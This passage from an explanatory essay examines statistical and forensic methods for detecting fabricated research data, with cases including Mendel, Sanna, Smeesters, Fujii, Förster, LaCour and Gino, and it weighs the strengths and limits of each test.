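- His rules treated the 8 in 800 as meaningful but the 7 in 27,000 as meaningless.
- He had rounded many of the comparison counts by a computer rule that did not match how she rounded.

The objection about rightmost digits is correct but doesn't explain the result. When counts are rounded to two significant figures, Mosimann's procedure uses the second digit unless it is zero. If the counts followed Benford's law, 1 would make up 12.9 percent of these digits and 9 would make up 9.7 percent, instead of 11.1 percent each. This departure is small and favours low digits, whereas Mosimann found too many 7s and 8s. The digits of counts bunched in a narrow range could depart further from equal frequencies.

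Her rounding habits are a more serious problem for the analysis. The machine's surviving tapes showed that she had rounded 19,890 to 19,000 and 1,736 to 1,800. Someone who rounds so loosely could easily introduce favourite digits into real data. ORI replied that in one set of counts with surviving tapes, the digits she had rounded herself were evenly distributed. But that set gave only 50 digits, too few to rule out a moderate preference. Both sides broadly agreed that a person had influenced the digits. They disagreed about whether the digits came from real counts, and the digit analysis could not settle that. Even ORI's other statistical expert testified that he would not infer fabrication from the statistics alone.

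The Secret Service had mainly tried to show that some pages and tapes were not produced when they should have been. For example, several of Imanishi-Kari's counter tapes from 1985 were on greenish paper, but the last dated green tapes in other researchers' notebooks were from January 1984. The HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996) explains why the panel found this unpersuasive. Many researchers threw their tapes away, so green ones from 1985 might not have survived. People at MIT also saved partly used rolls of paper and swapped printers without keeping records, which made it hard to match tapes by paper, type or ink. The examiners had assumed that she compiled the notebook in order as she did the experiments, but she had never claimed this. ORI said in its newsletter that the decision rested largely on the rejection of the Secret Service testimony,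 although the panel also called the statistical evidence unreliable.

The HHS Departmental Appeals Board also considered whether fabrication would have made sense. The data that ORI had analysed statistically were not in the *Cell* paper, and many of the questioned pages contained conflicting or bizarre results that did not help the paper's conclusions. ORI's own expert had testified that people who fake experiments usually produce data that are too accurate. Imanishi-Kari had also hired O'Toole to extend the work and let her use a notebook containing much of the problematic data. These are good reasons to doubt that she invented the results, but an informed fabricator could create similar doubt by adding a few useless or contradictory results on purpose. The Board briefly considered that she might have been trying to keep the data from looking too perfect, but saw no reason for her to invent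 results that could only attract attention.

Nobody independently established whether the disputed counts were real, so the ruling does not show that the digit test produced a false positive. The panel said that no hearing could absolutely rule out improper action. Imanishi-Kari had long suggested that investigators rerun the questioned experiments, but as far as the panel knew, nobody had accepted the suggestion. As in Schön's case, though, a successful rerun could not have shown that the original experiments took place.

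## Results that vary too little

People who invent data tend to underestimate sampling error, so their results often lie too close to a prediction or to one another. ORI's expert testified similarly in the Imanishi-Kari case that faked data are usually too accurate. Checks based on this idea helped expose Dirk Smeesters and Yoshitaka Fujii. They can yield very small probabilities, such as 1 in 508 quintillion in the dispute over the psychologist Jens Förster, but every such figure depends on assumptions about honest data that are sometimes wrong.

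### Fisher's analysis of Mendel

The most famous data that fit too well come from Gregor Mendel, the monk who worked out the basic laws of inheritance by breeding peas. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher examined his results in 1936. Mendel's theory predicts that when hybrid plants fertilise themselves, three offspring will show the dominant form of a trait for every one that shows the recessive form. Mendel counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, while an exact 3:1 split would have been 5,493 and 1,831. Chance typically produces a gap of about 37 seeds in a count this size, so a gap of 19 is not unusual.

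Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, calculated chi-square for each of Mendel's experiments and added up the values. If the theory is right and the counts were reported honestly, chi-square should equal its degrees of freedom on average. The table uses Fisher's figures as reproduced in Pires and Branco (2010), *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*.

| Experiments | Degrees of freedom | Chi-square | Probability of a worse fit |
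|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.1 | 0.95 |
| 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.2 | 0.74 |
| Two traits together | 8 | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| Tests of egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.7 | 0.9987 |
| Three traits together | 26 | 15.3 | 0.95 |
| Variation between plants | 20 | 12.5 | 0.90 |
| Total | 84 | 41.6 | 0.99993 |

All of these groups fit the expected results too well, though most only slightly. An honest repetition of the whole programme would fit this well about 7 times in 100,000. Pires and Branco simulated it a million times and got about 2 in 100,000. Fisher thought invented data would look like this because "most men underestimate the frequency of large deviations arising by chance".

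He had a further argument that does not depend on the overall fit. Plants with the dominant form are either pure or hybrid, and theory predicts two hybrids for every pure plant. To tell them apart, Mendel grew ten offspring from each and called the parent pure if none of them showed the recessive form. But each offspring of a hybrid has a three-in-four chance of showing the dominant form, so some hybrids would pass as pure:

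$$0.75^{10}\approx 0.056$$

Mendel should have classified about 222 of 600 plants as pure, because some hybrids would be mistaken for pure plants. He reported 201, close to the 200 he would have expected if he had overlooked these errors. A result at least this far below 222 would occur by chance about once in 29 trials. Another experiment, with 473 plants, showed the same pattern, and Fisher put the odds for both together at 1 in 444. Data that agree with an author's mistaken expectation are more suspicious than data that agree with a correct one, because genuine data should tend toward the correct value.

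Fisher suggested that an assistant "who knew too well what was expected" might have deceived Mendel. As a student in 1911, he had proposed that Mendel unconsciously classified doubtful plants in favour of his theory. By 1936 Fisher thought such bias could explain some of the seed counts, since seeds are often deformed or discoloured, but not the results that depended on classifying whole plants.

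Later writers have proposed many other innocent explanations. Mendel might have stopped counting when the ratio looked right, or thrown out experiments that he thought stray pollen had spoiled. The biology of pollen might make the counts vary less than simple chance would. Pires and Branco rejected all of these as biologically implausible, statistically wrong or inconsistent with Mendel's paper, and proposed their own. In their model, Mendel repeated any experiment whose fit was among the worst 20 percent or so and reported only the better of the two results. With this small amount of selection, the chance of a worse overall fit than Mendel's is 66 percent, so his results are unremarkable.

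The model shows how little selection it would take, but there is little evidence that Mendel did this. He repeated one experiment after getting 60 hybrids and 40 pure plants, a rather poor match for 2:1. The repeat gave 65 and 35, and he published both results. Pires and Branco point out that he also mentioned several further experiments without giving their numbers, which could have fitted worse. But they kept 2:1 as the expected ratio, so their analysis does not address Fisher's argument about the ten offspring. If they are right, Mendel left out results that fitted less well, which is selective reporting even if he did it unconsciously.

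Other biologists confirmed Mendel's theory from 1900 onwards, but that does not settle whether his numbers were honest.

### Simonsohn's analysis of Sanna

In 2011 the social psychologist Lawrence Sanna and his colleagues reported that people behave better when they are physically higher up. In one experiment, volunteers went up to a theatre stage, went down to the orchestra pit or stayed where they were, and then poured hot sauce for another person to taste. People on the stage poured about 40 grams on average and people in the pit about 86. Yet the standard deviations of the three groups, each of 15 people, were nearly the same, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65.

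Simonsohn (2012), in *Just post it*, asked how often honest samples would have SDs this similar. An SD calculated from a sample varies by chance, just as a mean does, and the typical size of this variation is called its standard error. For scores that follow a bell curve, it is roughly

$$\frac{\text{SD}}{\sqrt{2n}}=\frac{25.11}{\sqrt{30}}\approx 4.6$$

The three SDs should therefore have differed from one another by several grams, but they differed by about half a gram. Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, each time drawing three groups of 15 from bell curves with the reported means. Only 1.3 percent of the simulated experiments had SDs as similar as Sanna's. For the other two experiments in the paper, the figures were 5.3 and 2.6 percent. None of these results is very surprising alone, but when he simulated all three experiments together, only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers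 had SDs as similar as those reported.

He built the simulation to favour Sanna by assuming that the true spread was identical in all three groups. People who pour 86 grams would probably vary more than people who pour 40, and any such difference would make similar SDs even less likely.

Assuming a bell curve can make an author's results look more suspicious than they are. If scores are spread evenly over a range, their SDs vary only about 63 percent as much as those of bell-shaped scores, so close agreement is less surprising. To address this, Simonsohn collected studies by other researchers who had used similar measures and found that their SDs varied far more. After sharing his concerns with the authors, he also obtained the raw data, confirmed that there were no reporting errors, and repeated the simulation by drawing from the actual scores instead of a bell curve. The probability stayed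 about the same, at 11 in 100,000. In the raw data, the gap between the highest and lowest score was also nearly the same in every group, and in one experiment it was exactly 10 in all three groups.

Simonsohn had chosen the test because the SDs looked odd to him, which weakened the evidence, so he applied it to two other papers by Sanna. The probability of getting such similar SDs by chance was 5.6 percent for a small paper and less than 1 in 58 billion for one with three large experiments. He also compared 17 sets of SDs from Sanna's studies with 39 from a recent issue of a social psychology journal. All 17 of Sanna's sets fell below a certain level of variation, but so did four of the 39. Because about one ordinary set in ten is as uniform as Sanna's, Simonsohn needed many sets to make his case.

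Sanna left the University of Michigan at the end of May 2012, several months after Simonsohn raised his concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012). The Ann Arbor Chronicle's *UM* (2012) quotes *Nature*'s report that he had asked a journal to retract three of his papers, and adds that his previous university did not release the results of its review and that Michigan would not explain the resignation. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* later reported an eighth retraction. Simonsohn described the case as fraud, but without the review's results outsiders can't tell who altered or invented the data, or how.

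### Simonsohn's analysis of Smeesters

Smeesters and a junior colleague gave 169 people instructions in a red, blue or white folder, had them write about a model or a professor, and then asked them 20 general knowledge questions. They predicted high scores in six of the twelve groups and low scores in the other six. The six low means ran from 9.07 to 9.78 and the six high ones from 11.43 to 12.07. With about 14 people in each group and a standard deviation of nearly 3, the standard error of each mean was about 0.75. The standard deviation of the six means in each set was less than a third of that.

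Simonsohn again favoured Smeesters by assuming that the true means within each set were identical, although the theory did not require people with a red folder who wrote about Kate Moss to score the same as people with a white folder who wrote about Einstein. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced means as similar as those reported. Similar tests on two other papers by Smeesters gave probabilities of 0.011 and 0.23 percent.

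Smeesters promptly sent the data file, and Simonsohn noticed that no more than three people in any of the twelve groups had the same score. Genuine data would have contained more large clusters of identical scores, and only 21 of 100,000 simulations had so few. This finding was largely separate from the similarity of the means, since the two were only weakly related in the simulations, and no simulation reproduced both. Someone making up test scores might avoid giving many people the same one, much as people imitating coin tosses avoid long runs.

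Simonsohn also examined a study in which participants stated the most they would pay for each of two very similar T-shirts. People usually favour round prices, but multiples of five were no more common in this data than expected by chance. The prices for the two shirts were also negatively correlated, at −0.67, so people who offered more for one shirt tended to offer less for the other. When he repeated the study with the same shirts, the correlation was 0.80.

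Smeesters offered the Erasmus University committee several explanations, and Simonsohn argued that all of them would make the anomalies harder to explain:

- Smeesters said that he might have scored two questions wrongly. Scoring errors add random variation, so the means should have differed more.
- He said that people who answered one difficult question correctly might always have answered another correctly too. This would have put more people on the same score.
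- He said that he had removed people who failed a check on whether they had read the instructions. Removing careless answers reduces the SD, so the differences between means should look larger relative to it.

Simonsohn had also drawn his simulated samples from Smeesters's own data file. If a scoring error or a link between questions had affected the scores, it would have affected the simulated groups as well.

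Simonsohn's answer to the point about removing participants seems right if the rule for removing them ignores the results. It would not apply if a researcher kept removing people until each group's mean reached a target, which could easily make six means agree. But removing people this way would still be falsification, and it would not produce a negative correlation between two similar T-shirts.

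The university at first accepted something close to Smeesters's account. He could not produce the original data, and he admitted removing participants without disclosing it, which The Psychologist calls his "blue dot technique". In June 2012, Erasmus University Rotterdam said in its *FAQ zaak-Smeesters* (2012) that this was not fabrication and that the improbable patterns were probably due to data selection. By September, Simonsohn and Rolf Zwaan, who had chaired the committee, were convinced that Smeesters had fabricated some of the data, though he disagreed, according to Erasmus Magazine's *EUR-fraudster speaks* (2012). A later committee examined 22 more papers and brought the number with misconduct to seven, according to Retraction Watch's *Final report in Smeesters case serves up seven retractions* (2014).

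Computer-generated scores would pass the tests for means and SDs that are too similar, but the T-shirt data are harder to fake. Random numbers do not automatically include a preference for round prices or a link between what someone would pay for one shirt and for another. According to Simonsohn, undetectable fabrication requires knowledge of both the subject and sampling error.

### Carlisle's test and the Fujii trials

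Randomised medical trials allow a more general version of the test. Like the digit checks on the diet trial, it uses measurements taken before treatment starts, such as age and weight. A reader can calculate a p-value for the difference between the groups on each measurement. In an honest trial, these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A fabricator who makes the groups too alike will produce too many values near 1.

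Suppose two groups of 50 patients have ages with an SD of 10 years. The standard error of the difference between their mean ages is 2 years, so the means will differ by less than a quarter of a year only about 10 percent of the time. One match this close could easily happen by chance, but the probability that ten unrelated measurements would all match this closely is about one in ten billion.

Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, published many trials of drugs for nausea after surgery. In 2000 the German anaesthetists Peter Kranke, Christian Apfel and Norbert Roewer wrote to a journal that his data were "incredibly nice", because the number of patients with side effects such as headache was often identical in every group. The journal printed Fujii's reply, and he kept publishing for another decade.

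John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist, analysed 168 of Fujii's trials in the journal *Anaesthesia* in 2012. Of the 33 variables he examined, 28 did not vary as chance would predict, and for some the probability of such results arising by chance was below 1 in 10³³. Results from comparable trials by other researchers mostly varied as expected. Later that year the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists, which also looked for records and interviewed people, concluded that Fujii had fabricated data in 172 of 212 papers. The uniformity had been visible for twelve years, so a lack of statistical methods hardly explains the delay.

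In 2017 Carlisle applied a similar test to 5,087 trials from eight journals, which had already retracted 72 of them for fabrication or other reasons. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, he flagged 8 of the 72, seven of them by Fujii, and 82 of the other 5,015. If the test's assumptions were exactly right, he should have flagged at most about one of the 5,015 by chance.

Some of the 82 may be undetected frauds. But suppose for a moment that all of them are honest, and that fabricated trials fail the test as often as retracted ones did. If 2 percent of trials are fabricated, the probability that a flagged trial is fabricated is then

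$$\frac{0.02\times 0.11}{0.02\times 0.11+0.98\times 0.016}\approx 0.12$$

The true figure could be much higher, depending on how many of the 82 were fraudulent. Even so, the test missed almost nine in ten of the retracted trials. Carlisle later found far more problems in trials for which he had data on individual patients.

### Honest trials that fail Carlisle's test

Statisticians objected that several ordinary features of trials break the test's assumptions. Carlisle combined the p-values for different measurements as though they were independent, but heavy patients also tend to have high blood pressure and a large waist. If two measurements always rose and fell together, a result that occurs 1 percent of the time would appear in both. A standard method for combining independent results would then give a probability of 0.05 percent, when the true probability is 1 percent.

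Rounding can make the groups in an honest trial look identical. In the earlier example, about one trial in five would report the same mean age for both groups if the means were rounded to whole years. Treating those rounded means as exact would give a p-value of 1. Carlisle tried to allow for rounding, but the best way to do so depends on details that papers often omit. Many trials also balance their groups on purpose, for example by assigning men and women separately, which makes the groups more alike than simple random assignment would.

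The test also looks for groups that differ too much, which can result from fabrication or just as well from a mistake in assigning real patients. One trial that Carlisle flagged was PREDIMED, a Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet with about 7,400 participants. It had been published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013 and had influenced dietary advice around the world. When the investigators checked their procedures, they found that one researcher had assigned whole clinics to the same diet instead of assigning patients individually. Elsewhere, staff had often put members of the same household in the same group.

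People who share a home or a clinic tend to be alike, so assigning them together can make the groups differ more than assigning them individually would. In June 2018 the journal retracted the paper and published a new analysis alongside the retraction. The estimated benefits were similar when the investigators left out 1,588 people whose assignment was in doubt, although the investigators now described the evidence more cautiously. Carlisle's test had found a problem that reviewers had missed for years, but the problem wasn't fabrication.

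### The Förster dispute

Förster, a social psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, often compared a control group with two groups that had been given different prompts, for example to think about the whole of something or about its details. In 2012 a complaint to the university pointed out that in three of his papers, which covered about forty experiments, the control group's mean was almost always very close to the midpoint of the other two. The complaint put the probability of means this close to the midpoint at 1 in 508 quintillion.

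Even if the true effect were perfectly linear, with the control group exactly in the middle, sampling error should push the control mean off the line in most experiments. The complaint therefore did not depend on whether the theory was plausible. Assuming a perfectly straight line favoured Förster, just as Simonsohn's assumption of equal spreads favoured Sanna.

Koopman, Oort and Klaassen (2017), in *Evaluating the Scientific Veracity of PhD Theses*, give a formula for how far a control mean is from the midpoint in relation to its sampling error. With *n* people in each group, means *m* and standard deviations *s*, it is

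$$z=\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(m_1-2m_c+m_2)}{\sqrt{s_1^2+4s_c^2+s_2^2}}$$

where *c* marks the control group. In one experiment in a later paper that Förster co-authored, groups of about 14 people had means of 3.05, 3.48 and 3.92. The control mean was only 0.005 from the midpoint, although chance would typically have moved it by about 0.36. This gives a *z* of 0.014, and chance would bring *z* that close to zero about 1 percent of the time.

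Förster denied manipulating any data. He said he had discarded the paper questionnaires when he moved to a smaller office, and that he couldn't rule out tampering by someone who had collected or processed the data. Fisher had similarly suggested that an assistant might have tampered with Mendel's data. The university's committee found Förster's results extremely improbable but did not think this proved misconduct, since careless research practices might have contributed.

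This objection is serious because selective reporting can produce lines that are too straight. Suppose a researcher publishes only experiments in which the control group differs significantly from both other groups, meaning by at least two standard errors of the difference. If the outer groups are five standard errors apart, the control mean must fall within half a standard error of the midpoint. Without this selection, genuine control means would fall there about 44 percent of the time. Someone who ignored the selection would typically calculate a probability of 1 in 100,000 for forty such experiments. That is still far higher than 1 in 508 quintillion, so this kind of selection alone could not account for the pattern.

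The complainant appealed to the Dutch National Board for Scientific Integrity, which disagreed with the university. Retraction Watch's *Förster report cites “unavoidable” conclusion of data manipulation* (2014) translates the board's finding that someone must have manipulated the data. A journal retracted one of the three papers that year. In 2015 statisticians commissioned by the university reported strong evidence against eight of Förster's papers. In a later settlement with the German Psychological Society, he agreed to the retraction of two more, without admitting to manipulation. As in Sanna's case, nobody published a confession or records that could show how the data arose.

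### When a tiny p-value misleads

As with uneven final digits, a p-value is easy to misread if the reader chose the test after seeing the data. If Simonsohn would have been equally struck by any of 200 unrelated patterns in Sanna's paper, the chance of finding at least one as improbable as the similar SDs would have been about 3 percent. The number of papers checked matters too. Jonathan Levav, who wrote a paper with Smeesters, said in a comment below Retraction Watch's *Following investigation, Erasmus social psychology professor retracts two studies, resigns* (2012) that the paper's results had a probability of about 1 in 270, but anyone who checks a few thousand honest papers will find several with results that improbable.

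The investigation of the doctoral theses supervised by Förster shows how hard it is to stick to a test. Koopman and colleagues began with criteria from the 2015 report, and a paper based on two chapters of one thesis passed them. About 1 in 14 honest sets of experiments would produce a combined result as linear as the paper's, and the criteria flagged only results as rare as 1 in 1,000. Koopman and colleagues nevertheless called this very close to the threshold and carried out further tests. One of four groups of measurements gave a probability of about 0.2 percent, and they concluded that the evidence against the paper was strong. Allowing for all four groups would raise that figure to nearly 1 percent, and the measurements had already passed a related test.

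One of their measures also tends to make honest data look worse as the number of experiments grows. For each experiment they calculated an "evidential value", meant to show how much better the data fitted the idea that the groups' results depended on one another, and then took the product of these values. Every experiment they analysed had a value of at least 1, so adding an experiment never lowered the product. For another thesis, which they cleared, the product was 2.9 with the groups in their natural order and 30 in a different order. They avoided a false alarm only because their criteria also required at least two large individual values.

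The raw data gave much better evidence than the straight lines. Repeated ratings by the same people should usually be positively related, but some were negatively related, and 24 of 68 measures of reliability were zero. Förster had given the student the suspicious data already processed. She had collected the data for one chapter herself, and Koopman and colleagues found nothing wrong with that data. They also stressed that Förster's co-authors were not to blame.

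A wrong assumption about honest data can produce a far smaller p-value than a lucky search can. Suppose two groups of 100 patients differ in mean weight by 1.4 kilograms. The SD in each group is 10 kilograms, so this difference is ordinary. The standard error of each group's mean is 1 kilogram, and the authors mistakenly print that figure under the heading "SD". A reader who believes the heading will calculate that chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 10²² trials.

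Of the unretracted trials that Carlisle examined, 43 had probabilities below 1 in 10¹⁵. He listed fraud, unintentional error, correlated measurements and poor methods among the possible causes. A probability that small practically rules out chance, but a reader can't tell from it whether the cause was fraud or a mistake such as a mislabelled column.

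## Raw data, file histories and outside records

An honest trial with a mislabelled column and an invented trial can give the same tiny p-value, but their data files usually look different. John Carlisle found false data in 44 percent of trials when he could see individual patients' measurements, and in 2 percent when he had only summary statistics. Earlier versions of a file and records kept by other people can reveal more, because a researcher can't easily change them. A telephone call to a survey firm led to the retraction of Michael LaCour's study, and an earlier data file is central to Harvard's case against Francesca Gino, who denies fabricating data.

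### Patient data at *Anaesthesia*

Carlisle was an editor of *Anaesthesia* as well as a contributor. His paper *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020) reports on all 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. At first he asked for a spreadsheet of patient data only when something looked wrong, such as text copied from another paper. From early 2019 the journal routinely requested spreadsheets from authors in seven countries, including China, Egypt, India and Japan.

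| | Trials | False data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if it had so much false data that he thought a journal would have retracted it if the problems had emerged after publication.

Most of the gap between the two rows of the table seems to exist because spreadsheets made false data easier to detect. The comparison isn't a fair one, because he chose which authors to ask, but only 16 of the requests came before the routine policy, and without those trials the share with false data is still 43 percent. Differences between countries don't explain the gap either. Among Chinese trials, he found false data in nearly half of the 56 with spreadsheets and in only one of the 40 without.

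He coloured the cells by value to make repeats stand out, plotted each column in the order the authors had supplied, and examined the digits after the decimal point separately. One spreadsheet had 536 rows, and he saw its copied blocks of patients only after sorting them by age, height and weight. The journal had already published that trial, after five revisions and his own editing. He spent more than 24 hours on the file. Three other trials, all by the same authors, shared some patients whose age, height or weight changed from one trial to the next. He noticed this only when he compared the three files.

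Summary statistics rarely gave a warning. In 61 of the 73 trials with false data, Carlisle's test of measurements taken before treatment gave a p-value above 0.01, so a journal that asked for spreadsheets only below that threshold would have missed them. There were a few exceptions. One paper reported 32 counts of patients, and every count was even. If each was equally likely to be odd or even, and they were independent, the probability of this is

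$$0.5^{32}\approx 2\times 10^{-10}$$

Carlisle presumably happened to notice this pattern, but even if a thousand others would have seemed just as striking to him, the probability would still be below one in a million.

The figure of 44 percent can include honest errors as well as fabrication, because Carlisle counted data as false if they contained impossible values or incorrect calculations, whether or not the authors knew. His own paper gives the number of zombies as 43 in one place and 44 in another, an error that might have counted as false data. The zombie figure is closer to a measure of fabrication, but it includes trials whose authors he thought incompetent rather than dishonest. He said the paper's most important problem was that it recorded his opinion. He had no independently confirmed frauds to check his judgements against, and he was more willing to condemn a trial if its authors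 had sent the journal a zombie before. He did publish his reasons for each trial so that readers could compare their threshold with his.

Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, also found that identifying problematic trials often depends on individual patient data. The problematic trials all came from single centres and seemed to have fewer authors, but were otherwise hard to distinguish from the other trials.

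Much of what Carlisle found came from copying, which is an easy way to fill hundreds of rows with realistic patients because copied rows preserve the relations between age, weight and blood pressure. Someone who generated every patient separately on a computer would leave no repeats, but would have to get those relations right.

### LaCour's survey

In December 2014, *Science* published a paper by LaCour, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Donald Green, a professor at Columbia University. They reported that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made voters warmer towards gay people for more than a year. LaCour had supposedly surveyed 11,948 Los Angeles County voters several times. One main question was a "feeling thermometer", on which people rated gay men and lesbians from 0 to 100.

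David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students at Berkeley, admired the study and planned to extend it. In the replication dataset LaCour had posted, they noticed that people's answers were unusually stable and that response rates were higher than they expected, but they set their doubts aside. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) reports that when they launched a pilot that May, far fewer people responded than in LaCour's study. On 15 May they contacted the firm they believed had run his survey, hoping to learn its methods. The firm said it had no familiarity with the project, had never employed the person they asked for, and could not have done much of the recruitment the paper described.

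The denial alone might have meant that Broockman and Kalla had called the wrong firm. An honest author could easily have cleared that up by naming the right firm and producing a contract. But the call prompted them to re-examine the data, and within two days they and Peter Aronow, a political scientist at Yale, had a report for Green.

They found that the first round of thermometer ratings matched an existing national survey, the 2012 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project (CCAP). The share of people at or below each point on the scale never differed between the two surveys by more than 0.9 percentage points. A match that close would be normal for two random samples from the same population, but LaCour's voters supposedly came from one county, and many had joined because a friend or relative referred them. The largest gap between his ratings and those of the Californians in CCAP was 6 points.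 For five other sets of ratings, one from Philadelphia, one from Miami and three from national surveys, the largest gap was between 17 and 28 points.

The later rounds looked like the first with random numbers added. The table shows how many people in the control group of the paper's second study gave exactly 50 or 0. No canvasser had spoken to this group about gay marriage.

| Survey round | People | Answered 50 | Answered 0 |
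|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,203 | 231 | 1 |
| Second | 1,039 | 34 | 38 |
| Third | 1,055 | 23 | 38 |
| Fourth | 1,066 | 20 | 45 |

People with no strong opinion often choose 50, and nearly a fifth did so in the first round. Adding a random number drawn from a bell curve to each rating would scatter these answers around 50, as happened in the later rounds. It would also push some low ratings below 0, and if the fabricator replaced those with 0, the number of zeros would rise.

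A different answer format in the later rounds might have explained the missing 50s. The correlations between rounds make this unlikely. Suppose that each later round consists of the first-round ratings plus fresh random numbers, unrelated to those in any other round. The correlation between the second and third rounds should then equal the product of their correlations with the first:

$$r_{23}=r_{12}\times r_{13}=0.972\times 0.959\approx 0.932$$

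The correlation between the second and third rounds of LaCour's data was 0.931. It should have been higher, because when real people change their minds, some of the change usually lasts. A new answer format in those two rounds would also raise the correlation, because the same people would respond to it in the same way both times.

Broockman and colleagues took the CCAP ratings, added random numbers with a standard deviation of 8.4, and got a dataset statistically indistinguishable from LaCour's third round. They wrote that no single irregularity was definitive, but one simple procedure explained them all. This is much better evidence than a tiny p-value, because they proposed a specific method of fabrication and could test whether it produced matching data.

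Green asked *Science* to retract the paper on 19 May, four days after the call to the survey firm. WGBH's *An Author of Paper About Changing Minds on Gay Marriage Seeks Retraction* (2015) quotes his letter, in which he explains that he took the report to LaCour's adviser at UCLA, Lynn Vavreck, who confronted LaCour. Green told Broockman and Aronow that LaCour had confessed to falsely describing at least some details of the data collection. According to a notice quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, LaCour's lawyer later confirmed that LaCour had not made the payments described in the paper and that its statement about funding was untrue. LaCour still defended the study in a 23-page response. Discover's *The Problem With Michael LaCour’s Rebuttal* disputed his defense, noting that the first-round ratings and the CCAP ratings looked virtually identical.

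Green analysed only the files that LaCour posted, never the original records on Qualtrics, the online survey platform. He called this a serious mistake, according to Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025). A year after the retraction, Broockman and Kalla published a real experiment in which a ten-minute conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people, whatever the canvasser's gender identity. They have since repeated such work in various forms nine or ten times. If LaCour invented his result, he guessed partly right, and attempts by others to replicate it might have made him look honest.

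### The MIT paper on AI and materials

LaCour's critics knew which firm to call, but many authors promise their data source anonymity. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted a paper about a large American company that had given an AI tool to more than a thousand of its materials scientists. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. Prominent economists praised the paper. Its results were easy to believe because many readers already expected AI to speed up research. The company could also plausibly have wanted to remain unnamed.

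In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data and called for the paper's withdrawal. It cited student privacy and did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which facts persuaded it or whether they amounted to proof of fabrication. But sceptics could check some of the paper's claims without seeing any data, because the trial it described was so large. Few American companies employ that many materials scientists, and each could say whether it had run such a trial. A large increase in one company's patent filings should also appear in public records, though usually after about 18 months.

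Kalla told Retraction Watch that Stuart Buck, who had questioned the paper, was criticised for not being kind and understanding. Kalla saw a parallel with the concerns he and Broockman had faced ten years earlier.

### The evidence against Gino

Gino studied dishonesty at Harvard Business School. In 2021 the three behavioural scientists who run Data Colada, working with researchers who remained anonymous, gave Harvard a report alleging fraud in four of her studies. They made the allegations public in June 2023.

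One of the four studies, from 2012, tested whether people cheat less when they sign an honesty pledge at the start of a form instead of the end. Volunteers reported how many puzzles they had solved, for a dollar each, and claimed their travel costs. With the pledge at the top, 37 percent exaggerated their score, compared with 79 percent with the pledge at the bottom. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, examined the spreadsheet, which became public in 2020 through a replication by a team that included the original researchers. It was sorted by experimental group and then by participant number, but in the two groups that signed, eight rows were duplicates or out of sequence. In these eight rows alone, the difference in travel costs between the two groups gave a *t* value of 21.92. The bloggers had picked the rows by their position rather than their values, so if the rows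 had ended up there innocently, they should not have shown a larger effect than the rest.

The file also contained a partial record of the earlier order of its rows. An Excel file is a bundle of smaller files, and one of these, calcChain, lists the order in which Excel calculates the formulas. If someone moves a row, its formula keeps its old place in the list. Row 70 of the spreadsheet held participant 7, in the group that signed at the bottom. In calcChain, its formula came between those of rows 3 and 4, which held participants 3 and 10 in the control group. Participant 7 would have been there if somebody had later moved the row from the control group.

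Uri and colleagues found similar signs for other rows, but not all of the apparent moves helped the hypothesis. One row had apparently moved within its own group, which could not change the result, and they admitted that they could not explain every odd pattern in the list. calcChain also doesn't show who moved a row or why. Data Colada later found better evidence in an exhibit to Gino's own lawsuit, which compared the published data with a file supplied by her research assistant. Many published values were higher than the assistant's in the group expected to cheat more, and lower in the group expected to cheat less.

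Harvard's most informative comparison involved a 2020 study in which 599 people wrote about their hopes, their duties or what they had done the day before, and then rated how "dirty", "inauthentic" and so on a networking event made them feel. Gino and her co-authors had predicted that people would give high ratings after writing about duties and low ones after writing about hopes. Harvard's forensic firm compared the data posted online with the file in Gino's Qualtrics account. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, counts 104 people whose ratings differed between the two files. In the posted data, all the ratings were higher for the 88 of them in the duties group and lower for the 16 in the hopes group. The predicted effect appeared in the posted data but not in the Qualtrics file.

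Simmons and his colleagues had guessed much of this from the posted data alone. They had noticed that too few people in the duties group gave the lowest rating on all seven questions, and too many gave all 2s or all 3s. In the Qualtrics file, 76 of those people had given all 1s. Investigators can rarely check a forensic inference so clearly against an earlier file. Still, this is only one success, and the bloggers had chosen the study because the evidence looked strong.

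Gino suggested that the Qualtrics file might be the altered one, changed by someone who had once had her login details and wanted to hurt her. Simmons tested this by comparing the ratings with the few words each person had written about the event. One participant wrote that it made them feel dirty. The Qualtrics file has 7s for this person, the highest rating, and the posted data have 1s. Among the 104 people, negative words went with negative ratings in the Qualtrics file, but the relation was reversed in the posted data. If an intruder had altered the Qualtrics file, they would have had to start with ratings that contradicted what people wrote and change them to match. Simmons was not neutral, since Gino was suing him, but he published the data so that others could repeat the comparison. It supports the claim that somebody altered the posted data, though it can't show who did.

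### Harvard's decision and the lawsuit

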